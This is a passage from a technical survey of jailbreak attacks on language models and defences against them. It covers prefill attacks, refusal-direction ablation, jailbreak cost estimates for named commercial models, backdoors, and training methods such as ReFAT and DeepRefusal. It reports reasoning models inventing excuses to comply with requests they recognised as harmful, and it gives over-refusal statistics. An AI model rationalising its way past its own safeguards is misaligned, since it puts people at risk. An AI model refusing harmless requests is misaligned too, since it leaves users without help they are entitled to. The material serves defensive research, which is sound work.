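| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.4 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 14.8 |

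HARC greatly reduced harm scores at both model sizes and left average scores on general tests almost unchanged. In the small models it also mostly reduced over-refusal, which is unusual for a defence. DPO lowered the small Llama model's harm score further, to 0.067, but the model then refused 48.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal in the large models as close to the original level, but on CoCoNot it more than tripled in Llama and rose more than fivefold in Qwen.

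Some of the benefit came from ordinary refusal training. In a comparison on three of the attacks, the small Llama model's harm score fell from 0.492 to 0.233 with only the two terms for refusals and harmless predictions, and to 0.120 when the full method added coupling penalties on both the prompt and the answer. Penalising the prompt alone also gave 0.120, and penalising the answer alone gave 0.113. In the small Qwen model, the prompt penalty alone gave a slightly lower harm score than the full method. Penalising both positions therefore added little robustness over penalising one in this test, though it gave the lowest over-refusal on XSTest in both models.

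CodeAttack remained the hardest attack for HARC to defend against in all four models. In the two small models, its prompts still lay among the harmless ones after training. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen an existing harm signal, and CodeAttack prompts provide almost none. They suggest computing the directions from examples that include prompts disguised in this way. This would probably help more with known disguises than with new ones.

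A detector could also catch these attacks while the model writes its answer. When the original models were writing harmful answers, the harm signal was strong for DAN and PAIR and moderate for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content as it generates it. But they computed the harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may reflect the subject of the text rather than the model's judgement that the text is harmful. A detector could use the signal in either case. Chua and colleagues plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than it is on average.

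HARC has not been tested against attackers who know how it works and design their prompts accordingly. It offers little protection against attackers who have the model's weights, since further training on about 160 harmful examples undid it.

### Reasoning that overrides recognition

A reasoning model can recognise a harmful request and then reason its way to answering it, with no jailbreak from the user. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine open models that their developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. On 313 plainly harmful requests, the models they were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60–95% of the time, by a standard that counted even mildly harmful answers.

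In 20–60% of these failures, the model's written reasoning included an excuse that the user had not offered, such as that someone asking how to steal card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences. In more than 85% of such cases, the reasoning had also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal.

Yong and Bach also asked models directly whether the same requests were safe, and the models called them unsafe 95–99% of the time. This is limited evidence that the models recognised the harm, because every request was harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The written reasoning is stronger evidence, because the models raised the harm without being asked about it.

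The reasoning of one model, s1.1-7B, weakened its initial recognition that a request was harmful. In 102 cases, Yong and Bach measured the model's activations before and after each sentence that made an excuse. These sentences lowered the harm signal by 2.9 on average and raised a signal for compliance by 3.1. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, both signals barely moved. Raising the harm signal again after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

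*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in reasoning models and proposes training that corrects the steps at which a model overrides its first judgement. The excuses are also relevant to premise 4 because they are ordinary text, and Yong and Bach report that such sentences can jailbreak other models too.

Yong and Bach repaired this failure in s1.1-7B by adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to its 1,000 training examples. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did no worse on reasoning tests. About 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse, but the model was less compliant overall and refused anyway.

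## Answers begun by the attacker, and tests of released models

When a model refuses a request, it usually does so in the first few words of its reply. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies those words.

If the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of the answer to a request $x$ as $\hat y_{1:k}$, the model draws its own first token from the distribution

$$y_{k+1}\sim P(\,\cdot \mid x,\hat y_{1:k}).$$

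Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, explain that safety tuning often teaches a model to make refusal words very likely immediately after a harmful request. Once an answer has opened with agreement, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model begins its response to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, but goes on to refuse only 5% of the time after an agreeable opening. Without an attack, it gives a harmful answer to about one request in 100 (0.01 × 0.95). If the attacker writes the agreeable opening, the same model with unchanged weights gives a harmful answer to 95 in 100.

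Vega and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Qi and colleagues gave the usual explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), where they argued that the decision to refuse depends on the first few output tokens, so attacks that get past those tokens succeed. Other researchers have since trained models to resist prefills, used a second model to write better prefills, and combined prefills with adversarial suffixes. Until 2026, most studies covered only a few models and a few kinds of prefill, and they measured the models' behaviour but not their internal activity.

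### A harm signal that the attack cannot reach

Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, studied the internal workings of attacked models in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026). Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It refused all 100 harmful requests when they were sent alone, but 3% when the attacker began its answer with a short phrase of agreement. A check of the content found that 94% of the answers were coherent and harmful. Another experiment measured whether answers contained harmful step-by-step content, and only about half did.

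Kwon trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Requests that the model answered under attack scored an average of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. Used as a monitor, the classifier flagged every attacked request and raised no false alarms on ordinary harmless instructions.

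This result is perfect because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the prefill comes after the prompt. The classifier therefore receives the same numbers with the attack as without it. As Kwon points out, catching the attack amounts to distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and the classifier did this less well on unfamiliar wording. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests phrased like its training examples but 0.49 on unsafe requests from XSTest. It also flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and training it on a wider mix of harmful requests raised that figure to 64%.

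In a prefill attack, the model has already detected the harm at full strength before the attacker's start to the answer appears, but it still answers. The attack therefore doesn't work by keeping the input from triggering that detection. Zhao and colleagues found the same full-strength detection in some of the jailbreaks they studied.

### Reading a signal and acting on it

If the harm signal is intact, strengthening it might restore refusal. Kwon tested this by adding the harm direction to the activations during the attack, at a range of layers and strengths. With the best setting, the model again refused 83% of harmful requests, but it also refused 40% of harmless ones.

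A classifier can work with any number that is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, since its threshold can be set anywhere in the gap, and it doesn't change the model. Steering raises the number for every request, so a harmless one can end up looking harmful. The effect depends heavily on which tokens are steered. When the direction was added at every token, including those of the prompt, the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. When it was added at the same strength but only at the tokens of the answer, the model refused 48% and 12%.

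The two tasks also depend on different tokens. The classifier uses the end of the prompt, but the model computes its next word from the activation at the latest token, which under attack is the end of the prefill. Information about harm reaches that token only through attention, where it competes with the prefill, which makes an answer more likely.

The model also represents more than harm when it refuses. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its answers, once while it was refusing plain requests and once while it was complying under attack, and added the whole difference between the averages to its activations during new attacks. This restored refusal on 74% of 100 harmful requests not used to compute the difference, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Since the model was writing refusals in one condition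 and answers in the other, the difference probably includes information about the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse. If it contained only information about wording, the model should have refused more of the harmless requests.

Detecting a harmful reply from a model's activations is easier than finding the change in activations that would make the model refuse. For a defender, this favours a monitor outside the model, since ordinary software can stop the reply whenever the monitor's score is high.

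The experiments also support the idea that refusal depends on the start of the answer. Kwon split the span covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens into two halves. Restoring the harm direction over the first half brought back 42% of refusals, about the same as restoring it over the whole span (41%). Restoring it over the second half brought back 6%, even at double strength. Restoring it only at the point where the model takes over brought back 9%, so the decision does not depend on a single token, though the first half is only a handful of words in an answer that might run to several pages.

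To find out how a prefill affects the rest of the answer, Kwon blocked attention from the answer's early tokens to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens. In the base model, which has had no safety tuning, blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Prefills therefore seem to work mainly because language models learn in pretraining to continue a text in the way it began. Safety tuning adds a weak tendency to return to refusing.

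The evidence about mechanisms comes from small models, but the behaviour also appears in larger ones. Under the same attack, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of harmful requests, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refused 15%.

### Prefills on fifty open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested much larger models. They tried 23 kinds of prefill, each in five versions, on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A reply counted as a success only if two judge models both rated it as strong help with the request. The judges did not see the prefill, so the attacker's words could not make a reply look more harmful.

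With 115 prefills per request, some are likely to succeed by chance, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests without prefills, so a high success rate with them is weak evidence that the prefills had an effect on that model. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused much more reliably.

Among six large recent models, the most effective single kind of prefill (an opening the attacker writes for the model's answer) succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for most of the others. When the attacker could try all 23 kinds, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, at 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

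Some reasoning models resisted generic prefills better, perhaps because they write many more tokens before the final answer and so have more chances to switch to a refusal. This resistance is consistent with refusal that extends beyond the first few words, but it did not hold against prefills tailored to a particular model, which raised the success rate again.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

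Later tests by FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine work, show the same contrast in two of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When the researchers began its answer with a short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The text was the same for every request, so an attacker would need to find it only once.

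The model refuses less reliably outside such direct questions, even with no prefill. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models 735 harmful requests drawn from real conversations and let each model use software tools in an isolated environment. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives a compliance rate of 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and an average of about 15%. Arena's requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations, so the gap between 0.3% and 8.4% may be due to the subjects as much as the tools.

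Compliance also varied with the first step of the reply here. Models complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call and 2.1% of runs that began with text. Nobody forced the first step, so part of this difference may arise because models tend to call a tool when a request looks harmless. In 29.5% of cases, a model used a tool before it refused, so a model can still refuse after starting a task, though it may have done part of it by then.

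FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 compared a prefill with attacks that used only ordinary input. As Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test*, the model blocked every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three attacks then succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain:

| Attack | What the attacker had to write | Preparation time | Overall success |
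|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already public for an earlier model | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim to special authority | The user's message and the system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | Both of these and the opening of the reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The prefill took the most time and access but worked no better than the public jailbreak, so an attacker did not need to control how this model's answer began. The test is therefore good evidence for premise 4, that an ordinary input can get past refusal. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, as premise 3 requires, although the researchers did not examine its activations.

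All three attacks used DeepSeek's official API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model, so the failure did not depend on downloading the weights. DeepSeek could change what its service accepts, but it can't change the copies of the model that others already have.

### Filters outside the model

A provider that runs its own model can refuse to accept prefills. According to Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro, an OpenAI engineer told developers that OpenAI had no plans to allow them. A provider can also add filters, which are separate programs that check the request before the model answers it or check the answer as it appears. A prefill can't affect an input filter, for the same reason that it can't affect Kwon's monitor, and an output filter can stop a harmful answer however it began. As Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine note, someone who runs an open-weight model on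 their own machine can leave the filters out. Only a defence inside the weights, such as circuit breakers, stays with the model when someone downloads it.

Filters make it harder to learn about safety tuning from tests of commercial products. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that combines four public tests with a new one for common adversarial techniques. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and, to a lesser extent, for answering harmless ones of the same type. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without filters, because a motivated attacker would encounter them that way.

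That is a sensible way to compare risks to the public. But it compares a complete product with a bare model, so a better score for the closed product doesn't show that its developer trained the model to refuse more robustly. Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose a product stops 95 of 100 jailbreaks, 60 through an input filter and 35 through the model's own refusal. The model never received the 60 that the filter caught, so on its own it might have refused anywhere from 35 to 95 of the 100. Only a second test with the filter switched off would show how many.

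### Closed models under attack

Complete products differ widely in how much it costs to jailbreak them. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four closed models with software that broke known jailbreaks into parts and recombined them, sending several hundred thousand prompts in total. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimates the cost of finding one with this software. For Grok 4.5, the estimate is $58 for an attack that works in every domain and $24 for one that works for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

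These results show that text alone can defeat some closed products at very little cost, but that other products can resist such attacks. FAR.AI tested each product's defenses together, so the results don't show whether the two strong products resisted because of refusal training, filters or monitors of the model's reasoning. The dollar figures are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

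Newer closed models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For requests about biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini.

Repeating an attack raises its success rate, but by less than it would if attempts were independent. In Arena's test, 凤凰网 reports that attacks succeeded at least once in five tries for 28.8% of requests. If every try had an independent 15% chance of success, the figure would have been 56%. Models tend to fail repeatedly on some requests and keep refusing others. A provider that monitors its traffic can also block an account after repeated attempts, but it can't block someone running downloaded weights.

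Official tests of the public products are less common. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Brinsa's blog post *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), all four refused at first but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. This is evidence that persistent users can get past the safeguards of leading products, but four tests in two scenarios are too few to give a useful estimate of how often.

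Government institutes more often measure what a model can do than how well its safeguards hold. The British and American AI institutes tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series. They found that its safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions keep them on.

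The comparison therefore cannot show which safeguards are stronger. It is still relevant to premise 1, that harmful capabilities survive safety tuning. In that condition, the leading American models wrote exploits that gave full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks. Their weights contained this skill, and the public products rely partly on software outside the model to block its use.

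## Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed

One way to build a defence into a model's weights is to make refusal harder to bypass. If jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal, a developer can remove that signal during training and teach the model to refuse without it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary refusal training uses plain harmful requests. Adversarial training adds an opponent, a program that alters each request or its activations in whatever way makes a refusal least likely. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the alteration. Let $\ell_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)$ be the penalty when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the refusal $y$ a low probability after request $x$ with alteration $\delta$. The aim is

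$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T}\,\ell_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\Big].$$

$T$ is the set of alterations that the opponent may use, and it largely determines which attacks the model learns to resist.

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) trains a model against attacks that alter its input text. It keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes and updates the suffixes as the model changes. This is slow because every update involves trying many combinations of tokens. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) count 2,566 forward runs of the model for each one in ordinary refusal training. Their method, ReFAT, needs only 1.5 because it replaces the search with removing the refusal direction.

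### The ReFAT objective

ReFAT trains on harmful requests paired with refusals, $D_h$, and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, $D_u$. Its penalty is

$$L=p\,\mathbb E_{D_h}\big[\ell(y\mid x,\,r\text{ ablated})\big]+(1-p)\,\mathbb E_{D_h}\big[\ell(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E_{D_u}\big[\ell(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction and $p$ is 0.5. The model therefore has to refuse harmful requests both with and without the direction. The part for harmless requests discourages it from simply refusing everything.

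The refusal direction can change as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They ablated it in about the last three quarters of the layers. The finished model runs without ablation.

In the invented example, ReFAT changes a harmful request's activation from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and still requires a refusal. The model could meet this requirement by basing refusal on the content value, which an attacker cannot lower without losing the answer. It could also develop another refusal value in a further dimension, which the objective would reward equally but an attacker might then lower in the same way.

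### Evidence that attacks resemble ablation

ReFAT will help against jailbreaks only if they change a model's activations in a similar way to ablation. Yu and colleagues tested whether they do on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using four attacks: adversarial suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates. For each attack, they took the successful jailbreaks and averaged the change it made to the activations. In all three models, the average change pointed away from refusal far more than chance would explain.

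They then reset the refusal component of each jailbreak to its average level for plain harmful requests. All four attacks became much less successful. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, hardly changed, so the reset did not simply make them refuse everything.

Yu and colleagues conclude that these attacks all work by ablating the refusal direction. The reset supports the narrower claim that the attacks fail when the refusal signal stays at its usual level. The attacks may also need to change other things to succeed.

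The researchers also argue that ablation approximates the worst alteration an opponent could make. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions and ranked them by how much each weakened the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is weak support for the claim, because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions usually has little effect on refusal. A direction optimised by an opponent would be a better comparison.

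### Success rates before and after ReFAT

Yu and colleagues also trained each model on the same data without ablation. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for the original model, after ordinary refusal training, and after ReFAT, in that order. Each rate is an average over three automated judges.

| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3 | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6 | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6 |
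| PAIR | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5 | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8 | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9 | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5 | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5 |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5 | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
| Ablation | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4 | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1 | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8 |

Ablating the direction during training accounted for most of the improvement against suffixes, and for most of the improvement against ablation in Llama-3 and Mistral. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training accounted for about two thirds of the improvement against ablation. Ordinary refusal training also accounted for most of the improvement against handwritten templates in Mistral and all of it in Gemma.

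ReFAT caused little over-refusal. Llama-3 and Gemma answered about as many harmless XSTest prompts as before. The share that Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same share as after ordinary refusal training.

Some suffixes still succeeded against the ReFAT version of Llama-3. They often switched the model to another language, such as Italian, or to very informal English. Yu and colleagues point out that these contexts differ greatly from the harmless instructions they used to compute the direction, and suggest using more varied instructions.

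### DeepRefusal and random ablation

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced DeepRefusal, which ablates the direction at random layers and tokens. During training, the activation $x$ at layer $l$ and token $t$ becomes

$$x'=x-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x,$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Any given layer and token therefore loses the direction about a quarter of the time, and the model has to recover its refusal from many different points.

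Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal computes the direction once, from the original model. To prepare the model for prefill attacks, some of its training examples supply the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and require the model to switch to a refusal.

In Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal reduced the attack success rate from 92.5% to 0.2% for ablation, from 86.8% to 0.4% for prefills, and from 87.1% to 0.2% for CodeAttack. But in Mistral-7B, it reduced CodeAttack's success rate only from 86.5% to 73.5%.

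Xie and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on Llama-3-8B. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column is for a direction computed from the trained model itself.

| Training | Suffixes | Prefill | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | 62 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| With harmful openings | 50 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| With random ablation | 50 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
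| With both (DeepRefusal) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The model trained with random ablation alone never gave a harmful answer when the researchers ablated its refusal direction, but adversarial suffixes still succeeded against it half the time. This counts against the claim that suffixes work only by ablating the direction. They may also exploit the model's tendency to continue an agreeable opening, which would explain why it took both kinds of training to stop them.

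Random ablation increased over-refusal. On 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was 20.0% with the harmful openings alone, 28.5% when the ablation probability was 0.5, and 49.5% when it was 1. The paper doesn't report a rate for the original Llama-3, so it is unclear how much the full defence increased over-refusal.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training lets the opponent alter activations in any direction, up to a fixed size. In the original version, the opponent tries to make the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target, a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The opponent chooses

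$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,\delta),$$

and training then makes the refusal more likely with $\delta^*$ in place. The researchers altered the activations of the request's tokens at four layers. For jailbreaks, they combined this with refusal training and with similar alterations to the numerical form of the input.

In Llama-3-8B, prefill attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time originally, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after the combined method. The rates for adversarial suffixes were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. Refusal training therefore accounts for most of the improvement against these two attacks. Against PAIR, however, it raised the success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

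The method's main attraction is that it might stop attacks its developers have never seen. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with backdoors, which are secret phrases that make a model answer harmfully. DPO did little to remove most of them. Adding latent adversarial training made the models much safer when the phrases appeared, even though that training did not use the phrases. On one model, a safety score for replies to prompts with the phrase rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with DPO alone, and to 2.7 with both.

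Ablation still works well against models with this training. Xie and colleagues got harmful answers from the Llama-3 version 91.0% of the time, and Yu and colleagues got them 45.0% of the time. The two studies used different judges and different forms of ablation. Ablation may still work partly because the attack used in training alters only the request, while ablation also acts on every token of the answer.

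### How latent adversarial training reorganises refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues examined the original, untargeted version of this training in Llama 2 7B. They compared the resulting model with the standard chat model and with one trained to resist changes to the numerical form of the input. For each model, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, calculated the difference in activations within each pair, and broke these differences down into perpendicular directions.

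Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal out. The two largest directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences, compared with 54% in the standard model. Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%.

The researchers then computed a refusal direction from each model and ablated it. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

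| Model | Own direction ablated | Standard model's direction ablated | Latent-trained model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Trained on altered inputs | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues say that latent adversarial training helps against refusal directions from other models but leaves the model more vulnerable than the standard model to its own direction. Their evidence for this greater vulnerability is weak, because the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is small and the confidence intervals overlap.

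When the same direction was ablated, the latent-trained model refused more often than the standard one in both available comparisons. But the latent-trained model's direction was the most effective one to ablate in all three models. The training seems to have made the model somewhat more robust while giving attackers a better direction to remove, including from the standard model.

### Whether the signal moves, spreads out or disappears

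When training makes the old refusal direction useless, the signal may simply have moved. Researchers can test this by ablating the original model's direction and then one computed afresh from the trained model. Xie and colleagues ran both tests:

| Model with DeepRefusal | Original direction ablated | New direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, ablation probability 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, ablation probability 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 |
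| Llama-3 8B, ablation probability 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2 7B, ablation probability 0.5 | 0.0 | 36.9 |

The figures are attack success rates in per cent. At a probability of 0.3, the old direction had lost most of its effect on Llama-3, but the signal had moved to a new direction that could still disable refusal. At 0.5, the new direction rarely worked either, so refusal no longer depended on any direction that this method could find. Llama-2 still had a direction that could disable refusal after the same training.

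R2D2, which trains on adversarial suffixes without ablating anything, gives a different result. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of this training. At several points, they computed differences of means across layers and tokens and selected the best direction that they could remove without much effect on harmless prompts. This direction was in a late layer, 23 or 24, up to step 100, but had moved to layer 0, the first layer, by step 250.

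The effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the differences occupy, stayed close to 1.24 throughout, so the signal did not spread across more directions. A model trained on ordinary conversations was much easier to jailbreak even though its directions rotated more, so the amount of rotation does not explain robustness.

The refusal direction moved only in a limited sense. The late layers still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they no longer contained the best direction that met the condition on harmless prompts. The new direction in layer 0 was also less able to push harmless prompts towards refusal.

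Ablating it even made the model refuse more, the opposite of the usual effect. At step 500, ablation reduced the success of stored suffixes from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%. Ablating three directions at that layer raised those refusals to 96.8%. Perhaps the model had begun to refuse by default and needed information from the first layer to recognise a harmless request. The study covers one model and one training run, so other models may change differently.

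### Spreading refusal deliberately

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, by Coalson and Hong, describes training that spreads refusal over several directions. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that disables refusal, ablate it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the ablated activation is

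$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x.$$

Ablating all ten directions in the finished Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% in a version where each round of training had ablated only the newest direction. Ablating one direction at a time apparently lets the model return to using an earlier one.

The last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts. Since the model still refused with all ten removed, some of its refusal must depend on something else. Coalson and Hong suggest nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss.

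### Over-refusal and newly generated attacks

R2D2 shows how over-refusal can make a defence look better than it is. Lan and colleagues tested each version of the model with suffixes they had generated once and stored, and also generated new attacks against three versions. All figures are percentages:

| Training step | Stored suffixes succeed | New suffixes succeed | New AutoDAN prompts succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
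|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 27.0 | 22.8 |

At step 50, the model resisted every attack but gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary harmless prompts. Later in training, it became more useful but also easier to attack. At step 250, it looked more than ten times as secure when tested with stored suffixes as it did with new ones.

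Other defences hold up better when researchers rerun standard attacks. Coalson and Hong optimised suffixes, AutoDAN prompts and PAIR prompts against each defended model, and also ran three attacks that do not adapt to the model. Across five models, the attacks' average success rate was about 28% without a defence, 3.3% with DeepRefusal, 2.1% with latent adversarial training and 1.6% with Coalson and Hong's own method. On Gemma-2-9B, PAIR still succeeded 26.0% of the time against DeepRefusal, close to the 32.0% without a defence.

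These defences also differ in how often they make models refuse harmless prompts. The original Llama-3-8B answered 98% of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. This fell to 92% with Coalson and Hong's method, 70% with DeepRefusal and 60% with latent adversarial training. Coalson and Hong had trained their model on 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably improved its result.

ReFAT's results are less certain. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results. Xie and colleagues tested a version of DeepRefusal that, like ReFAT, recomputes the refusal direction during training. Ablation succeeded against this version 75.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 10.4% in Yu and colleagues' test of ReFAT. The two methods differ in other ways, including their training data, so this is not a direct replication.

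A standard attack is also easier to withstand than one designed around the defence. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that adds a decoy signal to harmful prompts, so that an attacker who computes a refusal direction removes the decoy instead. Attackers who estimated the direction again raised their success rate back to 65%. The published tests of ReFAT and DeepRefusal use standard attacks and ablation of various directions, but no new text attack that targets whatever the model now relies on to refuse.

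### The capability that remains

These objectives reward the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones normally, not for forgetting, so harmful knowledge can stay in the weights. It did in the DeepRefusal version of Llama-2, which gave harmful answers to over a third of requests once the researchers ablated a newly computed direction. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that latent adversarial training would remove the circuits behind harmful behaviour, but they say their results do not yet confirm this.

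An attack outside the training set might therefore still reach the capability. One candidate is Crescendo, in which a user approaches a harmful subject gradually over several messages. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that models often represent their own replies in these conversations as more benign than harmful, especially as the conversation gets longer. Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction may not help if the model no longer recognises the conversation as harmful. Yu and Xie's teams did not test attacks of this kind.

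A defence can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand, but they found it relatively difficult. When attacks take more skill and time, some would-be attackers can't carry them out, and a company that runs its own model has more chances to notice repeated attempts. The defence can also take little computing time. Training a model with DeepRefusal took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

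This reply is weaker for downloadable models. An attacker can search in private for as long as they like, and once they publish a jailbreak or an edited copy of the weights, other people can use it with almost no effort. An attacker can also train the model further on harmful examples, which Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude from their study.

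## Circuit breakers and their retesting

Adversarial training prepares a model to keep refusing when an attack interferes with its refusal signal. Zou and colleagues assumed that some input will eventually get past refusal, so they developed circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model so that its processing breaks down when it begins to write a harmful answer. An attacker who bypasses the refusal should then get gibberish.

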